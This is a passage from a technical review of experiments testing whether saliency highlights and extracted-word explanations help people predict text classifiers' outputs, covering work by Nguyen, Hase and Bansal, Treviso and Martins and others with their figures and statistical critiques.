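
In another experiment, Nguyen took the ten saliency words for each review and replaced some of them with random words.

| Random words among the ten | Correct guesses, all reviews | Correct guesses, network wrong |
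|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% | 77.4% |
| 2 | 79.9% | 73.5% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 68.4% |
| 6 | 73.8% | 67.4% |
| 8 | 64.6% | 57.7% |

Accuracy fell steadily as the highlights got worse, so the test is sensitive to the quality of the explanation. The first few good words seem to matter most. With ten random words, workers in the main experiment guessed correctly 53% of the time. Replacing four of them with good words raised this to about 74%, and replacing the other six added only 12 points more.

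The experiment doesn't show that better highlights improved workers' understanding of the network. Every replacement removes a word that supports the network's output, so someone who just counts the positive and negative words would also do worse. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, the time-series study that also varied the accuracy of its explanations, showed participants the classifier's output after each guess during training. Nguyen's workers got feedback only on the test questions, which came from a logistic regression model, so they had no chance to learn how the neural network tended to classify texts.

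### When the important words mean nothing to the reader

Some highlights misled workers even though they correctly identified what had influenced the network. The network classified one negative review as positive, and the words that omission picked out included "believes", "hair", "unhappy", "quentin", "fiction" and "clint". The network had learned to associate names like "quentin" and "clint" with positive reviews because of the particular reviews in its training data. Most workers guessed that the output was negative, presumably because "unhappy" was the only one of these words with an obvious sentiment.

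A similar problem occurred with an email from the atheism newsgroup. The network confidently classified it as Christian because of words such as "thank", "mail", "discussions", "seminary" and "proofs", all of which were more common in the Christianity newsgroup. Workers guessed atheism, which was clear from the text. The highlights showed which words the network relied on, but a reader without the training data couldn't tell which class "thank" or "mail" supported.

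Nguyen suggests showing how often each highlighted word occurs in each class, or which training documents were influential. Either would add some global information to a local explanation. For the email, Nguyen also suggests highlighting words that counted against the output, such as "atheists". That might have helped a worker see that some words had counted as evidence for atheism even though the network predicted the other class.

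### Do deletion measures predict human guesses?

Running an experiment with people is slow, so researchers often evaluate highlights automatically by deleting the highlighted words and checking how the classifier responds. Nguyen tested whether two such measures agree with human guesses. One is the share of words deleted before the prediction changes, which the previous section reported for several methods. Nguyen calls it the switching point. If w₁, w₂, … are the n words of a text, ordered from most to least important for the predicted class according to the explanation, then

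switching point = (smallest k such that deleting w₁, …, w_k changes the prediction) / n

Lower is better. The other measure is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. It uses the classifier's probability for the originally predicted class, f, and averages the result over all documents:

AOPC = average over texts x of [ 1/(K + 1) × Σ from k = 1 to K of ( f(x) − f(x without w₁, …, w_k) ) ]

Nguyen set K to 10. A high AOPC is good, because it means that the probability drops quickly as the words disappear.

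For example, suppose a classifier gives a 100-word review a 90% probability of being positive. Deleting the top word lowers this to 70%, deleting the top two to 55%, and deleting the top three to 40%, which changes the prediction. The switching point is 3%. With K = 3, the AOPC for this review is (0.20 + 0.35 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.26.

When whole methods are compared, the measures match workers' accuracy reasonably well. On reviews, AOPC was 0.008 for random words, 0.213 for LIME with 500 samples, and between 0.242 and 0.244 for the other three methods. Workers were also least accurate with random words, second least accurate with LIME at 500 samples, and about equally accurate with the rest. On posts, the switching point ranks all five methods in the same order as workers' accuracy, but the sizes of the differences don't match. The switching point was 53% for LIME with 500 samples and 27% for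 omission, yet workers' accuracy was almost the same, at 74.0% and 74.4%.

The agreement is much weaker for individual texts. For each explanation, Nguyen calculated the share of workers who guessed correctly and correlated it with both measures. If the measures predict human guesses, this share should correlate negatively with the switching point and positively with AOPC.

| Network's output | Reviews, switching point | Reviews, AOPC | Posts, switching point | Posts, AOPC |
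|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly positive | −0.14 | 0.16 | **0.13** | **−0.16** |
| Correctly negative | −0.20 | 0.15 | −0.20 | **−0.03** |
| Wrongly positive | −0.08 | 0.29 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| Wrongly negative | −0.28 | 0.37 | −0.18 | 0.34 |

For posts, "positive" means one of the two newsgroups. The figures in bold have the unexpected sign. The −0.03 is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two are statistically significant, so for posts that the network correctly put in the positive class, workers did slightly worse when the highlights scored better on the deletion measures.

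Nguyen calls the correlations moderate, which seems generous, since even the largest, 0.37, corresponds to only about 14% of the variation in ranks. The correlations may be low partly because only five workers judged each explanation, which makes the share of correct guesses noisy. But the data apparently include the random highlights, since Nguyen's regressions on the reviews cover 1,620 explanations, which matches 162 reviews times all ten conditions. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the easy distinction between real and random highlights, which is little evidence that the measures can identify the better of two good explanations.

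Nguyen attributes the reversed sign for some posts to noisy newsgroup data and to the network picking up on accidental features, like those in the email, which confused workers. The network's confidence could also have contributed. When the network is very confident, more words have to be deleted to change its prediction, so the highlights look worse on both measures. Confident predictions were also easier for people to guess. Together, these effects would push both correlations towards the wrong sign, although Nguyen doesn't test whether they account for the reversal.

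To separate these influences for the reviews, Nguyen fitted a regression that included the network's confidence and whether its prediction was correct. A 10-percentage-point increase in the switching point was associated with a decrease of about 3.7 points in crowd accuracy. But the whole regression explained only 18% of the variation in crowd accuracy, and the version with AOPC explained 13%.

Another problem with AOPC is that its highest and lowest possible values depend on the model and the text, as Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC*. They compare two linear models, each with four features, all present. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the output in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Deleting the features from largest contribution to smallest gives an average drop of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. Both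 explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer features.

The same thing could happen between two reviews if the classifier's prediction depends on a single word in one and on twenty in the other. Nguyen's correlations across texts therefore reflect both the quality of the highlights and how concentrated the evidence is. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score relative to the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text. In their experiments, this sometimes changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. Whether rescaled scores would predict human guesses better is an open question.

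### How much the highlights gave away

Nguyen's design left a clear opportunity for label leakage, especially because the highlights included only words that supported the network's output.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that explanations computed for the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is. In their example, a model estimates a patient's risk of death at 52%, and a clinician who has time to read only the highlighted parts of the notes would miss the evidence that the patient might survive. Similarly, a film review that the network rates 52% positive could have ten highlighted words of praise, just like a review it rates 99% positive. Workers would correctly guess "positive" for both without noticing that a small edit might change the first prediction.

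Hase and Bansal make this objection to Nguyen's study and two others, which used the same items for explanation and prediction. They also object that no earlier study had compared explained examples with the same examples left unexplained. Both points seem correct, so the 86.8% accuracy with omission highlights doesn't measure how well people understood the network or how much the highlights improved on plain text.

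The comparisons between methods are still informative. LIME with 500 samples and LIME with 5,000 samples could leak the output equally, yet on reviews the more precise version led to more correct guesses. The workers also didn't see LIME's predicted probability, so they had to infer the output from the words. The leakage makes the failures more convincing, because workers guessed wrong on about one review in seven and at least one post in five even while looking at words chosen to support the output. If people can't tell which class "quentin" supports while looking at it, they are unlikely to predict what the network will do with it elsewhere.

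González and colleagues disagree with Hase and Bansal's remedy of hiding the explanations during the test. They argue that this makes the task too hard to learn from a realistic number of examples, so people rely on their prior beliefs instead. Their own experiment kept the highlights in view but added a condition without any. The task was reading comprehension rather than classification, and 123 participants had to guess which words in a passage a model would pick as its answer. One model was deliberately bad and had learned to pick the question's last word where it first appeared in the passage.

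Without highlights, participants correctly guessed the bad model's answer 16% of the time, even though they saw its actual answer after every question. With gradient highlights, the figure was 69%. For a good model, the figures were 45% without highlights and 79% with them. This is strong evidence that highlights can help people predict a model that behaves very differently from them. But leakage could be even worse here than in classification, because a highlight can fall directly on the words the model chose.

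### Later studies with visible highlights

Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, ran a similar test with ten participants who had studied computational linguistics. The participants saw 80 film reviews and 120 news articles with heatmaps based on integrated gradients, and guessed the output of BERT, a larger neural network. They guessed correctly on 90.8% of the reviews and 79.8% of the articles, which had four possible topics instead of two classes. Where BERT was wrong, their accuracy fell to 74.5% and 70.2%. These results are quite close to Nguyen's, despite the different classifier and more educated participants. Participants did worse with extracted rationales shown alongside the full review than with heatmaps, guessing correctly 85.9% of the time overall and 58.4% where BERT was wrong. This study also had no condition without explanations.

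Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) report a higher score in *INTERROLANG*, which presents a system that answers questions about a classifier in a dialogue. Six people took part in the simulation test, four of whom had co-written the paper. Each worked through nine texts from three tasks: classifying remarks in a conversation, answering yes-or-no questions and detecting offensive tweets. Different kinds of explanation appeared in random order, and participants could guess the output whenever they felt ready.

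When the explanations included the importance of individual words, participants guessed correctly 91.4% of the time (32 of 35 cases). But they took almost four turns on average and had usually seen several explanations by then. The others could include a free-text justification or similar examples from the training data, so the accuracy can't be credited to the word scores alone. The result is weak evidence about highlights because the group was small, there was no control condition, and the participants had helped build the system.

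*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did include guesses without explanations. Its classifier, ECO-Concept, learns 20 "concepts", each of which marks related words in a text, and classifies the text with a weighted sum of how strongly each concept appears. Twenty-four people recruited online first classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles without help. They then saw explanations from one of four methods and predicted the model's output.

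| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

Accuracy was higher with every type of explanation, and for ECO-Concept the increase was about 16 to 18 points. But the two rounds may have differed in more than the explanations. Participants apparently classified the texts themselves in the first round and predicted the model's output in the second. They were also seeing the same texts for a second time. Every method was 80% to 90% accurate on the sampled texts, so judging the true label would already have produced a high score, and Sun and colleagues don't report results separately for the model's mistakes.

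Besides highlighted words, the explanations also showed participants how much each concept contributed to each class. In ECO-Concept these contributions add up to the scores that decide the output, so someone could get close to 100% on the beer reviews by comparing the contributions for the two classes, without reading the review or considering whether the concepts made sense.

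## Guessing the output from the extracted words alone

In another group of experiments, people see only the words that an explanation method picked out, with the rest of the text hidden. Because they can't read the whole review, it is harder for them to predict the output by doing the task themselves, although they still know what individual words mean. One list from a survey read "awful, bad, bad, bad, horrible, grade, turkey, instead, reason, dialog", and almost anyone would call that review negative. A less clear list from the same survey read "ridiculous, supposed, plot, plot, no, positive, anything, could, any, any".

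### Ten words from a film review

Chen and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on L2X, the word selector they introduced in *Learning to Explain*. The classifier was a neural network that was right on 90% of reviews from IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews. L2X selected ten words from each review, about 4% of the average review's 231 words. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website similar to CrowdFlower, judged 500 reviews from these words and matched the classifier's output 84.4% of the time. When workers instead saw one sentence per review, chosen to explain a different network, they matched that network's output 77.4% of the time.

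Chen and colleagues point out that 84.4% is slightly higher than the 83.3% that an earlier paper reported for people who read the original reviews. This comparison is weak, because the two figures come from different experiments and there was no control condition with random words. The 84.4% is also not the accuracy of a typical worker, since the final judgement on each review averaged several workers' answers. If three independent workers each guess correctly 75% of the time, their majority vote is correct with probability

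0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.844

In *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020) compared nine methods on 500 IMDB reviews by having 20 Tencent employees guess the classifier's output from the extracted words. Their own method trains a word selector against an adversary, a second network trained to recover the classifier's output from the remaining words, so the selector learns to leave as little useful evidence behind as possible. The employees guessed the classifier's output correctly on 93.0% of reviews with this method, 84.0% with LIME, 83.5% with L2X and 73.6% with plain gradients.

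With SHAP the figure was only 53.2%, about the same as a coin toss. This probably reflects a poor estimate of the Shapley values, because SHAP's ten words had little effect on the classifier's predictions. The classifier repeated its original prediction on 50% of reviews when given only those words, and on 99% when given all the other words instead.

The 93.0% may partly reflect leakage. Liang and colleagues' selector receives the classifier's output as an input, so it can select praise when the output is positive and criticism when it is negative. They argue that this input ties the explanation to the model. Without it, the classifier reproduced its output from the selected words on 92.5% of reviews, down from 98.5%. They report no human scores for that version.

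*An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) compares its method, AIM, with L2X and LIME. Like LIME, AIM fits word weights to the classifier's outputs on copies of a text with some words removed. But AIM trains one network to produce the weights for all texts and another to choose which words stay in the copies. Thirty university students judged 50 IMDB reviews, seeing only the ten words each method picked. They were right 90.10% of the time with AIM, 83.03% with L2X and 84.13% with LIME.

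These figures depend on how the researchers treated "neutral" answers, which people gave when the words expressed no sentiment or were evenly balanced. Liang and colleagues told people to guess at random in such cases. Chen and colleagues put neutral reviews in neither class when they computed accuracy, which leaves it unclear whether these reviews counted as disagreements or dropped out. Vo and colleagues excluded neutral answers but reported how common they were, so we can estimate what the other choices would have done:

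| Method | Neutral answers | Accuracy without them | Counted as coin tosses | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 8.4% | 90.1% | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| L2X | 12.2% | 83.0% | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| LIME | 19.2% | 84.1% | 77.6% | 68.0% |

AIM comes first either way, but LIME drops from slightly ahead of L2X to clearly behind it. Punctuation and common words such as "the" made up 37% of the words in LIME's lists, compared with 13% for L2X and 8% for AIM.

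Researchers also disagree about whether a list should repeat words. Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, which first appeared in 2019, consider repetition a waste. Their method, VIBI, chooses words t to maximise

I(t, y) − β × I(x, t)

where x is the review, y is the classifier's output, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards words that reveal the output, and the second penalises words that reveal a lot about the review as a whole. Bang and colleagues would therefore prefer "great, thought-provoking" to "great, great". AIM tends to select every copy of an important word, and Vo and colleagues count this as a strength. For guessing the output, repetition seems useful, since "bad, bad, bad" is hard to misread. VIBI's words led to correct guesses on 84.3% of reviews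 in Liang and colleagues' experiment, about the same as LIME's and L2X's.

Even a perfect score in these tests would show only that the words are sufficient, not necessary. Liang and colleagues also removed the ten words each method had chosen and ran the classifier on the rest of the review. The classifier still made its original prediction on 83% of reviews without L2X's words and on 59% without the words from Liang and colleagues' own method.

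### Why correct predictions are poor test items

Vo and colleagues used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly, to avoid confusion, and scored the students against the true label. Shen and colleagues also restricted their study of rationale length to correct predictions. This is the main weakness of both experiments, because the classifier's output always matches the true label, so the task-knowledge shortcut never fails. Any other classifier that got the same 50 reviews right would have produced the same answer key, even if the two classifiers got completely different reviews wrong elsewhere.

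Chen et al. and Liang et al. scored people against the model's output, and their samples presumably included some of the model's mistakes. But each paper reports only one score for all reviews, so we can tell very little about how often people matched the model when it was wrong. If L2X's classifier was wrong on 10% of the 500 reviews, an overall score of 84.4% could mean that people matched it on 93.8% of its correct predictions and none of its mistakes, or on 82.7% of its correct predictions and all of its mistakes.

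Extracted words could be most useful when the classifier is wrong. Bang and colleagues show a negative review of a gangster film that their classifier labelled positive, and they attribute the error to words such as "enjoyable" and "exciting". As with the Steve Martin review, a person who saw only those words would probably guess the output correctly. An experiment limited to correct predictions leaves out such cases.

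AIM's experiment shows that people can recognise a reviewer's opinion from ten well-chosen words, and do so more reliably with AIM's words than with LIME's. The test is a useful minimum standard, since words that look neutral to people are unlikely to help them predict the classifier's output. But it doesn't show whether people could predict that output from the same words when the classifier misclassifies a review.

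### Evidence for a wrong prediction

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, compared nine explanation methods on three tasks. They trained convolutional networks, which detect short sequences of words, to classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative and scientific abstracts as computer science, mathematics or physics. Half of the test texts were ones the networks had misclassified, and they reported the results for these separately.

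In the task closest to guessing the model's output, people saw only the three words or phrases that counted most towards the predicted class, and chose the document's most likely class. The task used 100 texts per dataset, all with a predicted class to which the network had given a probability above 90%. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each product review for each method, and one student or graduate judged each abstract.

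A confident answer scored 1 if it matched the network's output and −1 if it didn't. An unconfident answer scored 0.5 or −0.5, and "no preference" scored 0. If every answer had been confident, an average score of 0.64 would mean that 82% matched the output.

| Method | Reviews, network right | Reviews, network wrong | Abstracts, network right | Abstracts, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
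| Random phrases | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| LRP, words | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

LRP and DeepLIFT work backwards through the network and divide its output among the words. Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to score the phrases the network detected, and the decision trees imitate the network's final layers.

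People who saw only LIME's words usually guessed the network's output, even when that output was wrong. For one physics abstract that the network had classified as computer science, LIME's top three words were "paper", "Logic" and "circuits". Someone who saw only these words could easily make the same mistake as the network. Correct guesses of the network's wrong outputs are much better evidence than AIM's 90%, because people couldn't make them by working out the true class.

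LRP and DeepLIFT did reasonably well when the network was right, but their scores for misclassified product reviews were close to zero. An experiment with only correct predictions would not have shown this difference. Both methods generally did better with phrases than with single words, probably because phrases give some context. On abstracts, even random phrases did about as well as LRP's single words, perhaps because the evidence is spread out, as in Nguyen's newsgroup posts.

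LIME's words helped people guess individual outputs, but this success didn't carry over to the other two tasks. In one, people saw highlights from two networks, one clearly more accurate than the other, and had to choose the more reasonable network. On product reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlights in this task.

In the remaining task, people guessed the true class of texts on which the network was unsure. They saw the evidence for and against its prediction, along with the probabilities. When the network was wrong about a product review, the average score with LIME was −0.45, so people mostly repeated its mistake. Convincing evidence for a wrong class lowers scores on this task, although it raises them when people are asked to guess the network's output.

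### Explanation as a message

In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) treat explanation as communication between an explainer and a listener. The explainer sees a text and the classifier's output and sends a message, which in their experiments is a set of words from the text. The listener, a person or a simple model, sees only the message and guesses the output. The communication success rate (CSR) is simulation accuracy with the full text hidden. In the human experiment, two people judged 200 IMDB reviews from words shown in a shuffled cloud. They could mark themselves unsure but still chose a class.

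Unlike most researchers in this area, Treviso and Martins report how often people matched the classifier and how often they matched the true label. With two classes, the difference between these scores reveals what happened on the classifier's mistakes. If e is the share of reviews it gets wrong, and b is the share of those on which people guess its output rather than the truth, then

CSR − accuracy = e × b − e × (1 − b) = e × (2b − 1)

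Correct predictions cancel out because they count equally towards both scores. The classifier was wrong on 8.2% of all test reviews. Assuming the same rate among the 200, we can estimate b for each method that explained this classifier:

| Words from | Matched the classifier | Matched the truth | Estimated match on classifier's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 73.5% | 73.0% | 53% |
| Attention | 89.25% | 88.25% | 56% |
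| Erasure | 89.25% | 86.25% | 68% |
| Jointly trained explainer | 96.75% | 89.25% | 96% |

Attention is a set of weights inside the network that determines how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. Erasure is similar to word omission. Attention and the jointly trained explainer differ by only 7.5 points in overall agreement, but apparently by about 40 points on mistakes. The estimates for mistakes are rough because they are based on about 16 cases.

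Treviso and Martins trained the joint explainer and a machine listener together so that the listener's guesses would match the classifier's output. The explainer needed only 2.7 words per review on average. A pair trained this way might develop a code, with the explainer picking out "bad" whenever the output is negative, for example, whatever the classifier relied on. To discourage this, they banned common words such as "the" from the messages, rewarded the explainer for imitating the classifier's internal state, and usually hid the classifier's output from the explainer.

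The explainer's vocabulary was still narrow. Its messages had an entropy of 6.05, compared with about 9.4 for attention and erasure. If these figures are in bits, they are equivalent to about 66 equally common words and more than 600, respectively. When the explainer always had access to the output, the machine listener matched the classifier 99.9% of the time, but the vocabulary shrank to the equivalent of about 13 words. So the 96.75% shows that people understood the message, but not necessarily that the message described how the classifier reached its output.

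Liang and colleagues found signs of a similar code when they trained their selector without the adversary. A separate network could recover the classifier's output from the selected words 99.3% of the time, but the classifier made the same prediction from those words only 78.3% of the time. The selector was probably encoding the output in its choice of words, and the separate network had learned to decode it.

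People can't always read such codes. Treviso and Martins also tested a classifier that decides how two sentences are related, for example whether one contradicts the other. The listener saw one sentence in full and a few words from the other. With the jointly trained explainer, the machine listener matched the classifier 93.5% of the time, while people matched it only 58% of the time.

On the same task, people who saw words chosen by attention matched the classifier 72% of the time and the true answer 82.75% of the time, presumably because the full sentence gave them enough information to use their own judgement. People can therefore go back to relying on their own knowledge of the task even when they see only part of the text.

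### How many words people need

Shen and colleagues tested the common assumption that the shortest sufficient rationale is the best one for people. Their two-part rationale model, LimitedInk, selects a fixed percentage of the text. They trained a separate version for each of five lengths, from 10% to 50% of the review, and extracted five rationales from each of 100 film reviews. As a control, they selected the same amount of text at random, in about the same number of separate pieces.

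Workers on Mechanical Turk guessed whether each review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Rows of dots of random length replaced the hidden words to hide the review's length. Each assignment contained five different reviews, one at each length, and no worker saw the same review twice, so that workers could not piece a review together from several rationales. The 110 workers completed 1,169 of the 1,400 assignments.

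With 10% of the text visible, people's accuracy was 0.61 with LimitedInk's rationales and 0.63 with random words. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference, but their test compares which labels people chose, not how often they were right. Based on the number of assignments, each condition had about 585 judgements, so a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The 10% rationales were no better than random words, but the experiment doesn't show that they were worse.

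Longer rationales did help, mainly on negative reviews. The table shows the percentage of negative reviews that workers correctly labelled negative:

| Share of text visible | LimitedInk | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 57% |
| 20% | 61% | 60% |
| 30% | 76% | 61% |
| 40% | 76% | 63% |
| 50% | 78% | 63% |

On positive reviews, workers' accuracy with LimitedInk and with random words was much closer. With either one, they correctly labelled 78% of these reviews when they saw 30% of the text and 84% when they saw half. One possible reason is that workers tended to guess "positive" when the visible text was unclear.

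Overall accuracy with LimitedInk levelled off once the rationales contained around 40% of the text. Shen and colleagues contrast this with earlier rationale models, which typically extracted 10% to 30% of each review in the same dataset. They acknowledge that their findings cover only one dataset and one model.

Short explanations can work, though. L2X's ten words were about 4% of an average IMDB review, and Treviso and Martins's joint explainer used even fewer. The choice of words seems to matter more than the number. LimitedInk's selector learns to pick text that its own classifier can use, which may not make sense to a person. Shen and colleagues cite a short rationale that relies on "life-affirming", which sounds like praise but doesn't reflect the reviewer's opinion.

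More text doesn't necessarily make a classifier easier to predict. Treviso and Martins found that their machine listener matched the classifier more often as messages grew, but less often once they became too long. A message that includes every word gives no information about which words mattered to the classifier. All of LimitedInk's test predictions were correct, so longer rationales may have helped only by showing people more of the reviewer's opinion. On a misclassified review, the extra text might lead people to the true label instead of the classifier's output.

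## Learning from explained reviews, then predicting new ones

Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations of some reviews help people predict the classifier's output for new or edited ones. In the experiments with visible highlights and extracted words, people instead guessed the output while looking at an explanation of the same text.

### Two rounds of guesses

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Each worked with one explanation method and one dataset, after a screening test on the method and the procedure. Two people failed the screening and one rushed through the tasks, so Hase and Bansal left them out. Ten of the remaining 29 came back to try a different method and dataset, bringing the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

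One dataset consisted of short excerpts from film reviews, and a neural network classified each excerpt as positive or negative with 81% accuracy. The other was a table of personal records, which a second network used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

The forward test had four stages:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
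2. They guessed the model's output for 16 or 32 new examples, without looking back at the first set.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They guessed the outputs for the same new examples again.

The estimated effect of the explanations is the accuracy in stage 4 minus the accuracy in stage 2.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw a text, its true label, the model's output and an edited version of the text. They guessed the model's output for the edited version, then guessed again with an explanation of the original output in view. An algorithm made the edits by replacing up to five words with words that tend to appear in similar contexts.

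Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME showed five words with their weights, a baseline, and the total.
- Anchor, a later method from the inventors of LIME, showed a rule: if certain words are present, the model will very probably give the same output even when other words change.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of word changes that ended by flipping the prediction.
- Prototype showed the stored example most similar to the text, along with up to six words that accounted for the similarity.
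- Composite combined the other four.

Prototype differs from the rest because it is a classifier in its own right. It turns a text x into a list of numbers g(x) and compares this with stored prototypes p for each class c:

score of class c = largest value of e^(−‖g(x) − p‖²) over the prototypes p of class c

The model predicts the class with the nearest prototype. It was about as accurate as the original network, but any benefit from its explanations might not carry over to ordinary classifiers.

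### What changed after the explanations

Before they saw any explanations, participants predicted the output correctly 62.7% of the time on text and 70.7% on tabular data. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost afterwards, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
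| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant: LIME on tabular data (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). No method clearly helped on text.

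Every response appears in this table twice, once by data type and once by test. The text column combines the forward and counterfactual tests, and the forward column combines text and tabular data. LIME's +0.99 on text could be the average of +10 in one test and −8 in the other. Hase and Bansal don't report the forward test on text separately, even in their appendix, although it is the most direct test of whether people can learn about a text classifier from explanations.

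The two tests seem to have gone differently. Averaged across the five methods, weighted by number of responses, accuracy fell by 0.1 points in the forward test and rose by 6.1 points in the counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype's explanations may help only when people can see them next to the text. Memory could be part of the reason, since some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the 16 examples.

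These results don't show that LIME helps more with tables than with text. If we treat the two groups as independent, the difference between +11.25 and +0.99 is 10.3 points with an interval of about ±13, so it could be zero.

There is still good reason to expect a difference. Every row of a table has the same columns, so what someone learns about the effect of education on one person's prediction is likely to be relevant to the next. LIME's explanations of 16 short texts cover at most 80 different words, most of which probably won't appear in any given test sentence. Participants would have to generalise from "funny" to other words of praise, which they could already do without LIME.

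### Two edited sentences

Hase and Bansal describe one counterfactual item where explanations seemed to help and one where they didn't. The first is the sentence that ends in "a funny moment or two", which the model classified as positive both before and after the edit. LIME's positive weights for "funny" and "moment" added up to 1.04 with the baseline, while "sucks" had a weight of −0.23. The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so there was little reason to expect a different output. Prototype's explanation supported the same prediction. Its most similar example also criticised a film before adding "but" and something kinder, and the explanation marked "but" and "funny" as important.

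Among the participants who saw LIME or Prototype, three of six guessed this item correctly before the explanations and five of six did afterwards. This is very weak evidence, because six people tossing coins would get at least five right about 11% of the time.

The model classified the original version of the second item, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive. It classified the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. After seeing explanations, only seven of 13 participants predicted this change, and no method improved on the first round.

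LIME's explanation was actively unhelpful here. It had a baseline of 0.91 and gave each of its five words a weight smaller than 0.04 in either direction. Whichever of those words are present, LIME's formula gives a total above

0.91 − 5 × 0.04 = 0.71

which is comfortably positive. Three of the five words had been replaced, but nothing in the explanation suggested that replacing them could flip the output.

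Anchor's rule had only one condition, the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied once that word was gone. It also gave no information about "teary". Decision Boundary showed an edit that made the output negative, in which the film became "sappy" and "unique with human events", but participants couldn't tell whether the model would treat the new sentence similarly. Prototype showed a sentence praising a first-time director and marked no words as important.

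None of these explanations showed how the model would treat the replacement words. This was harder to guess because the words were oddly chosen. Nobody would write "devoid events" in a film review, so knowing English doesn't help much in predicting the model's response. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that their edited sentences are often unlike real reviews, but argue that a model must still classify them and that people should be able to predict how. That is reasonable if the goal is to understand the model completely. Someone who only wants to predict how it will classify ordinary reviews might care much less about these cases.

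### Did people know which explanations helped?

Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for how well they showed why the system "thought what it did". On text, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.78, even though accuracy rose by only one point. Decision Boundary had the lowest, 3.85.

In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal could compare each rating with whether the same person then guessed correctly, and they found no clear relationship. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in expected accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

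This doesn't rule out a relationship, as Hase and Bansal point out. If each extra rating point added 5 points of accuracy, people would do about 15 points better with explanations they rated 6 than with those they rated 3. Still, researchers shouldn't use ratings in place of a prediction test without further evidence.

### How large an effect could the experiment detect?

LIME's interval on text runs from −8.6 to +10.6 points, so its explanations could have made people noticeably worse or noticeably better at predicting the model. The interval excludes a gain as large as the 26 points we estimated for visible highlights in Nguyen's experiment.

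The experiment could have missed smaller benefits. An interval of ±9.58 implies a standard error of 9.58 / 1.96 = 4.9 points. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 13.7 points. If LIME improved accuracy by 10 points, an experiment like this would detect it about 53% of the time. It would detect a 5-point improvement about 18% of the time.

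The intervals are wide because each group had so few people. LIME on text had 190 responses, about as many as three people would produce if each answered 32 items in both tests. A group that small could easily include someone who was unusually good at the task or misunderstood the explanations. Hase and Bansal calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling both participants and test items, which is the right approach in principle but tends to understate the uncertainty when there are so few people.

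The average change on text across all five methods was +1.8 points, with an interval of roughly ±5 if we treat the groups as independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the groups saw the same test items, but this is still moderately good evidence that these explanations didn't, on average, improve predictions on text by 10 points or more.

The two positive results are weaker evidence because they come from 20 comparisons. With a threshold of p = 0.05, we would expect one false positive even if no explanation had any effect. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of two or more would be 26%. They aren't independent, because each response counts twice, so this figure is only a rough guide. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), a study of image classifiers that included a counterfactual test, lowered its threshold to p = 0.0083 to correct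 for multiple comparisons. Neither of Hase and Bansal's positive results would meet that threshold.

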